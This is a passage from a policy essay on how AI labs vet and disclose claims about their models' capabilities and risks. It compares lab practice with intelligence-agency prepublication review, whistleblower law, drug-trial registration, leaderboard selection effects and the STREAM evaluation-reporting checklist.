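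In a 2025 post, OpenAI partly agreed with its old critics, writing that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it was preparing for a world in which very powerful AI arrives in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release, said none of the caution had depended on that idea. In his view, OpenAI had released the model in steps and learned from each one, as it says it does now, and many security experts had thanked it. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof in which "concerns are alarmist" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The psychologist Gary Marcus said the post itself felt like "marketing".

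The absence of a disaster cannot settle this dispute. If a lab delays a release whenever it estimates a 20% chance of serious harm, and its estimates are exactly right, four out of five delays will look unnecessary afterwards. A lab that wants people to judge its caution fairly should say in advance how likely it thinks the harm is, so that they can check its record over many warnings.

By 2026, some people at OpenAI thought warnings about AI had become too effective. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in April that some talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). A week earlier, a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, and the authorities found his manifesto, which warned of human extinction. Lehane criticised both "doomers"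 and people who promise a life of leisure, and wanted the industry to explain better how AI would benefit families.

Lehane made two complaints, one about accuracy and one about consequences. He said that extreme predictions had not come true, which a reviewer can check for any prediction with a date. The complaint about consequences is harder for a reviewer to apply. If a true, well-supported warning frightens people, that is a reason to word it carefully, but a lab that drops it because it is frightening is underclaiming.

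Many Americans both distrust the labs and fear AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must hold both views. They evidently don't reject every warning just because they distrust the companies.

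Other surveys found similar results. In a YouGov survey from October 2025, 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four said that technology firms were not doing enough to prevent harm. European surveys also found distrust of technology executives, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026). These polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether fear or distrust is growing.

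Fear and distrust are compatible. A reader who suspects that a lab is secretive should find its silence more worrying, as the rise from 2.7% to 13% shows. Distrust may therefore weaken a lab's reassurances more than its warnings. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) interprets a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings. They may, but people could also have reached the same view from news about rogue AI agents or from films.

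These surveys don't test Brundage's remark directly, because he was talking about policymakers and the surveys sampled the general public. They also don't show that past overclaims caused the distrust. To test that, researchers could show some people a lab's overclaim and its retraction, then show everyone the same well-supported warning and compare how many in each group believe it.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

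Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the charge that warnings about AI risk serve corporate interests. Some critics say the warnings advertise the product, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular version is that the big labs want the government to shut out smaller competitors by imposing rules that only the big labs can satisfy.

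The blogger Scott Alexander considers all three clearly false. He points out that researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. In the 2024 survey that produced the 2054 estimate, over half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Most of them were academics with no company affiliation. He also notes that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology.

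This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence about how companies use them. A chief executive can fully believe a warning that the sales department also finds useful, and a company can choose to publicise the sincere warnings that make its models look impressive.

Warnings do invite regulation and lawsuits, so a common reply is that they are a strange way to advertise. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and a suit filed in November 2026 to stop the development of the most advanced models cites company leaders' warnings.

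Economists have studied when costs like these make a statement more believable. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that senders who can visibly throw away money can sometimes communicate more than those who can only talk. The cost helps if senders who did not believe their own message would be unwilling to pay it.

By that standard, the companies' warnings are only moderately convincing. A lawsuit would hurt a company, but regulation could hurt smaller rivals more than a large lab, in which case a cynical large lab might welcome it. Former employees give clearer signals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the fast scenario that he and Lifland graded, risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach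 to safety. Neither seems to have been advertising a product, which makes their sincerity easier to believe, though they could still be wrong about the risk.

If labs warn about risk to advertise their models, their public statements should make those models sound more powerful than their private ones do, which outsiders can sometimes check. In August 2026, Anthropic's public report instead made the speed-up of its research sound smaller than the private version did. One case can't settle the matter, and it doesn't test the theory that labs issue warnings to shut out competitors. But a reviewer who can see the private evidence doesn't have to guess at motives, because a warning needs the same support whether or not it helps sell the model.

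## Government prepublication review and the speech it must not stop

For more than 50 years, US intelligence agencies have checked what their staff publish. In *prepublication review*, a current or former official submits a manuscript to an agency before showing it to a publisher, and the agency cuts whatever it considers secret. Courts have ruled on the system several times, so its rules are much clearer than any AI lab's.

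### Who must submit, and what

The duty to submit writing for government review comes from a contract. The CIA makes its staff sign a secrecy agreement that still binds them after they leave. Officials and contractors at other agencies sign a similar agreement before they can see the most closely guarded intelligence, and an AI lab employee who got that access would take on the same duty.

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after almost 14 years. He published a spy novel and a critical magazine article, and was planning a book. In 1972 the government obtained a court order requiring him to submit anything he wrote about intelligence, including fiction. Marchetti argued that the First Amendment forbade this. Chief Judge Haynsworth (1972), in *United States v. Marchetti*, upheld the agreement but set limits:

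- The CIA may block only information that is classified and not already public.
- It must answer promptly, within 30 days at most.
- The author can ask a court to review a refusal, but has to bring the case himself.

Marchetti remained as free as anyone else to criticise the CIA.

A court would ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. It would not ask whether the classification made sense, because a detail that looks trivial to a judge may matter a great deal to someone who knows the context. Judge Craven agreed with the result but thought an author should be allowed to try to prove that a classification was arbitrary. The same court later moved a little in this direction in *Knopf v. Colby* (1975). According to the Cato Institute, it required that information be both classified and classifiable, so a "secret" stamp alone was no longer enough.

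Current staff face a broader test than former staff. The Defense Department calls its process a "security and policy review". The CIA can stop a current employee from publishing an article if the article might interfere with the agency's work.

An author who skips the review can lose everything the book earns. Frank Snepp published a book about the CIA in South Vietnam without submitting it. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled that he had breached his duty of trust and had to hand over his profits. He had already received about $60,000 in advances. Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, objected that the prepublication review agreement existed to protect secrets and that Snepp had revealed none.

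The majority also pointed out that an author who gets clearance can publish without fear of liability. AI lab staff might welcome that assurance. Benjamin De Kraker, who says xAI threatened to fire him over a post that mentioned Grok 3, had no comparable way to find out in advance what he could write.

### Delay, overreach and the agencies' defence

The agencies mainly argue that authors can't judge what is dangerous. A former officer knows only part of an operation, and a harmless-looking date or place could identify a source when combined with other facts. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, testified that Snepp's book and others like it had done serious harm. He said that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that foreign intelligence services had complained. Stevens suspected that these sources and services feared leaks of real secrets, which Snepp's book did not contain.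 The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that no agency could reassure its partners without a dependable procedure.

Reviewers have an incentive to cut too much, since they will be blamed for a secret that slips through but rarely for removing a harmless passage. The CIA first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book but dropped about half of them, leaving 168, after negotiating with his lawyers, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry on the book, *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*. Knopf printed the book in 1974 with blank spaces for the deletions, so readers could see how much was missing.

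Reviews can also take far longer than 30 days, and a deadline is of little use if the agency can start a new review after it passes. John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted a memoir in December 2019. In April 2020, after many changes, the career official reviewing it concluded that nothing classified remained. The White House then began a second review and never cleared the book. The official later said through her lawyer that political appointees had interfered. Bolton published the book in June anyway, and the government sued him but dropped the case a year later.

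Five former officials challenged the whole system in *Edgar v. Haines*. They complained of long delays and vague rules, and said favoured senior officials got faster and more sympathetic reviews. They also said the process discouraged people from writing at all, which is probably the hardest harm to measure because nobody counts the articles that officials decide not to write. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, the plaintiffs argued that the rules gave officials "sweeping discretion to suppress speech" and lacked proper safeguards.

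In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the challenge to prepublication review. It found the reviews reasonable and the rules clear enough about what to submit and what reviewers could remove. The ruling settles whether the system is constitutional, at least in that court, but the system could still be slow and unfair.

### A reviewer of secrets doesn't check facts

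Prepublication review checks manuscripts for secrets rather than accuracy, so an agency can block a true account of a real operation and clear a former official's false story about one that never happened. The Defense Department requires cleared books to carry a notice that clearance does not imply the material is accurate.

A review like this can make the public record less accurate. Suppose staff at a lab draft 100 capability claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. A secrecy reviewer blocks 30 of the true claims because they reveal something sensitive, but none of the false ones, because they don't. Of the 70 claims that reach the public, 20 are false, so the error rate rises from 20% to about 29%. These numbers are invented, and some false claims do contain secrets, but the error rate will probably rise whenever sensitive claims are more accurate than the rest.

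Readers might have trusted Kevin Weil's Erdős post even more if they had heard that OpenAI "reviewed" its staff's posts, although a reviewer looking only for secrets would not have checked whether the claim was true.

### The cryptography disclosures

Some capability claims are dangerous because they are true. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to say about their models' ability to find flaws in encryption.

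Most internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. The widely used RSA method, for example, would fail if someone could quickly factor a very large number into its two primes. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem, and newer *post-quantum* standards rely on other mathematics chosen to withstand quantum computers.

At first Anthropic published what its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), posted in July, described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further work on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. The new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to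 threaten deployed systems, according to the cryptographer Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026).

The labs also had unpublished results. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. Outsiders had only rumours. On 28 November the consultant Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to doubt that labs were withholding dangerous results, but a week later two labs confirmed that they were.

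On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

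Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, posted that his firm had been briefed on "something" that was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a very common version of RSA.

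Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They were moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

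The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement contains almost no information about capability. It names no model or cipher and gives no elicitation details, measure of success or evidence. Those omissions are reasonable, because naming the cipher would tell attackers where to look. But "not an immediate threat" doesn't tell readers whether there could be a threat next year. According to VandeHei, the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the statement is true but sounds milder than the labs' own view, much like Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" in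 August.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid and agreed that there was no immediate threat. Readers don't know how closely the centre's experts examined the mathematics. Still, this shows that an official body outside the labs can give an opinion on novelty and correctness without revealing the result, which is about the best readers can hope for when the evidence has to stay secret.

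Staff face a harder problem when rumours spread. Suppose people online claim that a lab has broken ciphers A, B and C, when it has broken only C. If employees truthfully deny the first two claims but decline to comment on the third, they reveal that the lab has broken C. So they have to stay silent about all three, even if the false rumours are causing a panic. Haynsworth's ruling treats rumour similarly. Marchetti could repeat anything officially disclosed, but he could not confirm something just because the press had speculated about it.

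### The reported request to pause research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) also cites a report from The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had already told researchers in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that could break cryptography. He reportedly warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

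VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every lab complied. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources, and the companies did not mention a pause in their joint statement. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

Goldwasser accepts that labs should be careful about disclosing flaws in systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong because people openly tried to break it, and that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in the field, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement.

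According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials worried instead that China could steal the labs' work and use it to break encryption. The disagreement depends largely on how far ahead the American labs are. If rivals would find the same flaws within months, a pause mainly delays defenders. But if the labs are years ahead and their security is poor, their research is worth stealing. Outsiders can't settle this without the discovery dates, which the companies are withholding.

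The government may already be reviewing unreleased AI models as well as its own employees' books. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A 2026 executive order set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of advanced models. Senator Budd's office notes in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, and argues that open findings benefit the whole research field. If lab employees learn a model's true score from these assessments, the law could one day bar them from correcting a false score.

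### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

The First Amendment restricts the government but not private companies, so a lab can ask for promises that the CIA could not enforce, as OpenAI did in 2024.

When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that April, he refused to sign a *non-disparagement* clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces his account, in which the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose equity he had already earned if he did not sign within 60 days. A former CIA officer may criticise the agency freely as long as he reveals no secrets, but these terms covered criticism based entirely on public information. The threatened penalty was also harsher than Snepp's, since he lost only what he earned from the book.

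OpenAI promised to change its policies after the terms became public in May. Mowshowitz objected that the company had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the old agreements, which is different from cancelling them.

OpenAI had also recently dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future superhuman AI. By his account, he wrote a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected against Chinese espionage, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. He received an official warning from human resources. When the company later fired him, he says, it told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

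OpenAI's stated reason for Aschenbrenner's departure was a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He says he had removed the confidential parts, and that the only line the company could point to was about planning for human-level AI in 2027–2028, information he considered already public. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. Outsiders have seen neither the document nor the company's investigation, so they cannot tell which account is right. If staff could submit such a document and get a written answer, both sides would at least know before it was shared whether the company objected.

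On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter that became known as "A Right to Warn". Eleven came from OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. They argued that labs know a lot about their systems' capabilities and risks that the public does not, and that confidentiality agreements silence the few people who could hold them to account. They asked the labs for four commitments:

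1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and no retaliation through equity.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. A culture in which staff can discuss risks openly, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed with the spirit of the letter but called it a serious error. He thought the fourth commitment would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be "outright dangerous". He would have preferred a narrower request for freedom to discuss risk without confidential material. He also worried about damage to trust between labs and their employees. He wrote that staff had always been able to voice worries about AI in public because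 they respected one red line about confidential information.

Achiam's summary of the fourth commitment is somewhat unfair, because the signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate internal process first and avoid revealing more than necessary. But they also wanted staff to be free to go public until such a process existed, and they thought none did. The cryptography findings illustrate Achiam's worry, since an employee who published those flaws to warn people would also have helped attackers. This risk is an argument for protecting reports to someone who can act on them, but a much weaker one for stopping an employee from saying in general terms that a danger exists.

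Mowshowitz thought the first three requests should be uncontroversial and the fourth was "asking a lot". He also doubted there was only one red line, because OpenAI's current staff did not speak publicly as if they were that free.

### What a lab's review may not block

US law protects some statements from an employer's review, whatever the employee has signed.

| Law | Who it protects | What the employer may not block |
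|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including former staff | Contact with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible breach of securities law |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employees, but not supervisors | Joint action over pay and working conditions, including public statements |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier lab staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act |

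Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Requiring people to ask first can break the rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the cases with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody the warning had stopped. The rule also covers private companies. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

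A lab that wants to vet every outside statement needs an explicit exception for regulators. The exception also helps accuracy, because an employee who thinks an investor filing exaggerates a model's abilities can tell the SEC without first asking the people who wrote the filing.

The labour law protects few capability claims. If engineers post together that 80-hour weeks are wearing them out, the law probably protects them. It is much less likely to protect a post that only calls the company's model overrated, because workers can lose protection when they attack a product without connecting their criticism to a labour dispute. The National Labor Relations Board has also changed its test for workplace rules several times as its majority shifted, so a broad social media policy lawful under one board may be unlawful under the next.

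SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closest to what the letter's signatories wanted. They had complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 also protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger and report it, even if the lab has broken no law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the protection covers only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws.

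OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in the same month. The OpenAI notice says staff may report to the SEC, the labour board, the federal equal employment agency and California's attorney general, so the company accepts that all three laws in the table give its staff an agency to report to. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline, which it opened in April 2024, two months before the letter. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of potential violations, and some issues may reach the board's audit committee. The signatories had wanted an independent expert body to receive reports as well.

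None of this gives staff a general right to correct the public record with confidential evidence. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee who knew that the company's private estimate was just below 2 might have thought "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading. The employee could have reported it to the SEC if investors seemed likely to be misled, or to California's attorney general if the employee's job and the danger met SB 53's conditions. The three laws probably would not have protected an employee who posted the private figure online.

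## Drug-trial registration and results disclosure

US drug law requires companies and universities to publish the results of many trials, including results they would rather keep to themselves, whereas a government reviewer can stop a former spy from publishing but can't make anyone publish. No similar law requires AI labs to publish their disappointing test scores.

### What the journals left out

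A drug company must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance about each trial it plans to use to get a drug approved. Afterwards the company hands over the results and the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians redo the analysis. Doctors mostly read journals rather than the FDA's files. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two for 12 antidepressants, which companies had tested on 12,564 patients in 74 trials.

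| The FDA's reading of the trial | Trials | Looked positive in print | Looked negative or unclear in print | Never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

About half of the trials had positive results, but a doctor who read every published paper would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%.

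The 11 papers in the middle of the table are the closest to an ordinary overclaim. In each trial, the drug failed on the main outcome the researchers had chosen beforehand, and the paper presented a different, favorable result as the main outcome. Nine of the 11 left out the failed result.

The journals also made the drugs look more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference in scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the scores' standard deviation. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, or 32% higher. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%. The drugs did beat placebo on average, but doctors overestimated how well they worked.

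A reviewer who checked the 40 accurate papers one at a time would have had no reason to object to any of them. Much of the distortion came from the 22 unpublished trials. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit these trials or the journals had rejected them.

### Register first, report within a year

Congress passed the main disclosure law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), in 2007. A more detailed rule took effect in January 2017, according to the government's summary page, *FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*. The rule covers most trials of drugs and medical devices but exempts phase 1 trials, the small early studies that mainly test safety. It works in four steps:

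1. The sponsor registers the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.
2. The entry fixes the outcomes. Under the regulation, which the government publishes in the eCFR, the sponsor must name each main outcome, the scale used to measure it and the time of measurement. "Less pain" would not be enough, but "change on a ten-point pain scale after eight weeks" would.
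3. The sponsor submits the results within a year of the trial's primary completion date. The law firm Foley's *Clinical trial transparency enforcement* (2026) notes that this applies to good and bad results alike, whether or not the product ever reaches the market.
4. If the results don't arrive, the FDA can send a warning and then a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that does nothing for another 30 days risks fines of $10,000 a day, according to another firm, in McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*.

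Medical journals had acted earlier, in 2005, when the members of an international committee of journal editors began refusing to publish any trial that wasn't registered before it enrolled anyone, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* The editors' rule is stricter than the law about when researchers must register, but it doesn't require them to post results, according to University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024). *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that by July 2024 the database described more than 500,000 studies, most of them outside the law's scope. Researchers seem to register readily when they would otherwise lose a publication, though funders' rules probably help too.

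US rules also require drug advertising to present risks fairly alongside benefits, and they bar companies from promoting an experimental drug as safe or effective before approval. Company scientists can still present trial data at a conference. This distinction between promotion and scientific exchange would suit AI labs fairly well. A lab could publish a full test report on an unreleased model, while its executives did not tell customers that the model was safe.

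### Many sponsors ignore the law

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at all. Companies had about three times the odds of meeting the deadline compared with universities and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors that ran many trials met it far more often than small ones.

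More results have arrived since then, but the gap is still large. In April 2026 the FDA announced that it could find no results for 29.6% of the overdue trials that the law very probably covers. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, by the campaign group TranspariMED, reports an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures differ partly because the law is badly drafted. The FDA has to search a trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. A disclosure rule for AI labs should make clear to outsiders which tests it covers.

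The FDA has rarely used its enforcement powers. In July 2026, its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices, the oldest from 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies received letters in October. The agency also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers in March. TranspariMED, which had suggested the reminders, expects hundreds of missing results to appear. The lawyer Christopher Morten worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

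European regulators have similar trouble. A 2026 study found that half of Europe's medicine trials were breaking a new transparency law, and the European Medicines Agency responded in July with a set of measures, according to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026). Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials that ended in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones.

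Compliance is much better among trials that support an approved drug than among trials overall. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at psychiatric and neurological drugs. Results were in the registry for 10% of the 101 trials from before the law applied and for all 41 later trials. Among the earlier trials with disappointing results, 17 of 29 never appeared in a journal or appeared with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six later trials, a very small sample. These sponsors wanted approval from a regulator that already had their data, which was probably a stronger incentive than a fine nobody had ever paid.

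The antidepressant literature has improved as well. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11%, and the exaggeration in effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Vilazodone was the worst case, with both of its positive trials published in journals and none of its five negative ones. The study lists no registry number for any of those five. The newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, so registration may not explain all of the improvement.

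Registration doesn't guarantee an accurate paper either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between registry and paper in 74% of late-stage trials published in leading journals, a comparison that was possible only because the registry existed.

### The same steps for a model

Most of these steps have a natural equivalent in AI testing.

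| Drug trial | Test of an AI model | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Register before the first patient | Register before the first scored run | Announcing only the tests that went well |
| Fix the main outcome | Fix the benchmark, the scoring rule and the elicitation | Switching from one attempt to best of ten after seeing the scores |
| Report every registered trial | Report every registered run, including crashed and repeated ones | Rerunning until the score looks good |
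| Publish negative results | Publish the tests on which the model failed or did not improve | Hiding failures behind a few successes |

Suppose a lab plans to test its new model, Heron 4, on 50 mathematics problems and 50 medical ones. It registers both tests, with one attempt per problem and a limit of ten million tokens. Heron 4 then solves more of the mathematics problems than Heron 3 did, but no more of the medical ones. Staff can still post only the mathematics result, but anyone can check the registry and ask about the medical one. A reviewer inside the lab can do the same in a few minutes, before the post goes out.

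Null results matter even more for claims about open problems, and OpenAI's statistics on its mathematical attempts were a step towards publishing them.

The law's 21-day grace period would be useless for benchmarks, because a lab can run one in an afternoon, see the score and then register. A drug trial takes months, so nobody knows the result three weeks after the first patient enrols. Requiring labs to register first would also be easy to evade, because nobody outside would notice if a lab had already run the benchmark privately. A drug company can't do a private trial run so easily, since it needs hospitals, doctors and patients. A lab's own logs would record the private runs, so someone independent would have to be able to read them.

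Labs also run far too many tests to register them all. Engineers test a model constantly while they build it, and most of those runs contain nothing useful to the public. An exemption like the one for phase 1 trials could cover this work, as long as the lab never cites an exempt run in public.

### The best of 27

A lab can exaggerate a model's ability without a single false measurement, just by testing many versions and publishing the best score.

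Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers to the same question, asks them to vote for the better one, and turns the votes into ratings. Suppose a lab enters 27 variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300. Because each variant gets a limited number of votes, its measured rating will differ from the true one by a random error. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 10 points.

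A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. The chance that all 27 avoid this is 0.977 multiplied by itself 27 times, which is only a little over half. So there is nearly an even chance that at least one variant will look 20 points better than it is. The average score of the best variant depends on how many the lab tries:

| Variants tested | Average score of the best one |
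|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 1,306 |
| 5 | 1,312 |
| 10 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 1,320 |
| 100 | 1,325 |

With 27 variants, the top variant scores about two standard deviations above its true level. Most of that exaggeration comes from the first few extra variants, so a lab can mislead people by testing only a few.

The lab can fix this with little extra effort by picking its winner, collecting new votes on that variant alone and publishing only the second rating, which will average 1,300. Real variants differ in quality, so a real winner would usually keep part of its lead in the second round.

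The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a lab wants a model to look safe. If the lab tests 27 equally dangerous variants and publishes only the lowest score, the danger will look two standard deviations smaller than it is.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies could privately test several model variants on Chatbot Arena and retract scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The study also found that some companies got much more of the Arena's data than others. In its experiments, even limited extra data produced relative gains of up to 112% on a test made from similar questions, so a model can learn to please the Arena's voters without getting better in general. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as useful to developers.

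The variants were surely not identical, so the study does not show that Llama 4's rating was 20 points too high. But there was a more basic problem with the rating Meta advertised when it announced the Llama 4 model Maverick in April 2025. That rating, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard, belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked far lower once the Arena tested it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, much as OpenAI had mentioned o3's unusual computing setting, but few readers noticed.

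Leaderboard operators could set conditions for listing AI models, as medical journals did for publishing drug trials. They could refuse to list a model unless the company agreed beforehand that every variant's score would stay public, and the listed version was the one on sale. Companies want to be listed, so the operators could enforce these conditions without a law.

### A checklist for dangerous capabilities

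Medicine also has checklists for what a trial report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues cite one of them, CONSORT, as a precedent for STREAM, their standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote STREAM in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, though at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. They fall into six groups: the threat the test is about, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and how the lab interpreted the results. One criterion, similar to trial registration, is that the lab reports what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion and whether it registered this in advance.

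*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied 23 of the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of them, and no report met the other seven. On their best-reported tests, OpenAI met or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind five of 19. None of the three gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or the conditions that would have changed its conclusion.

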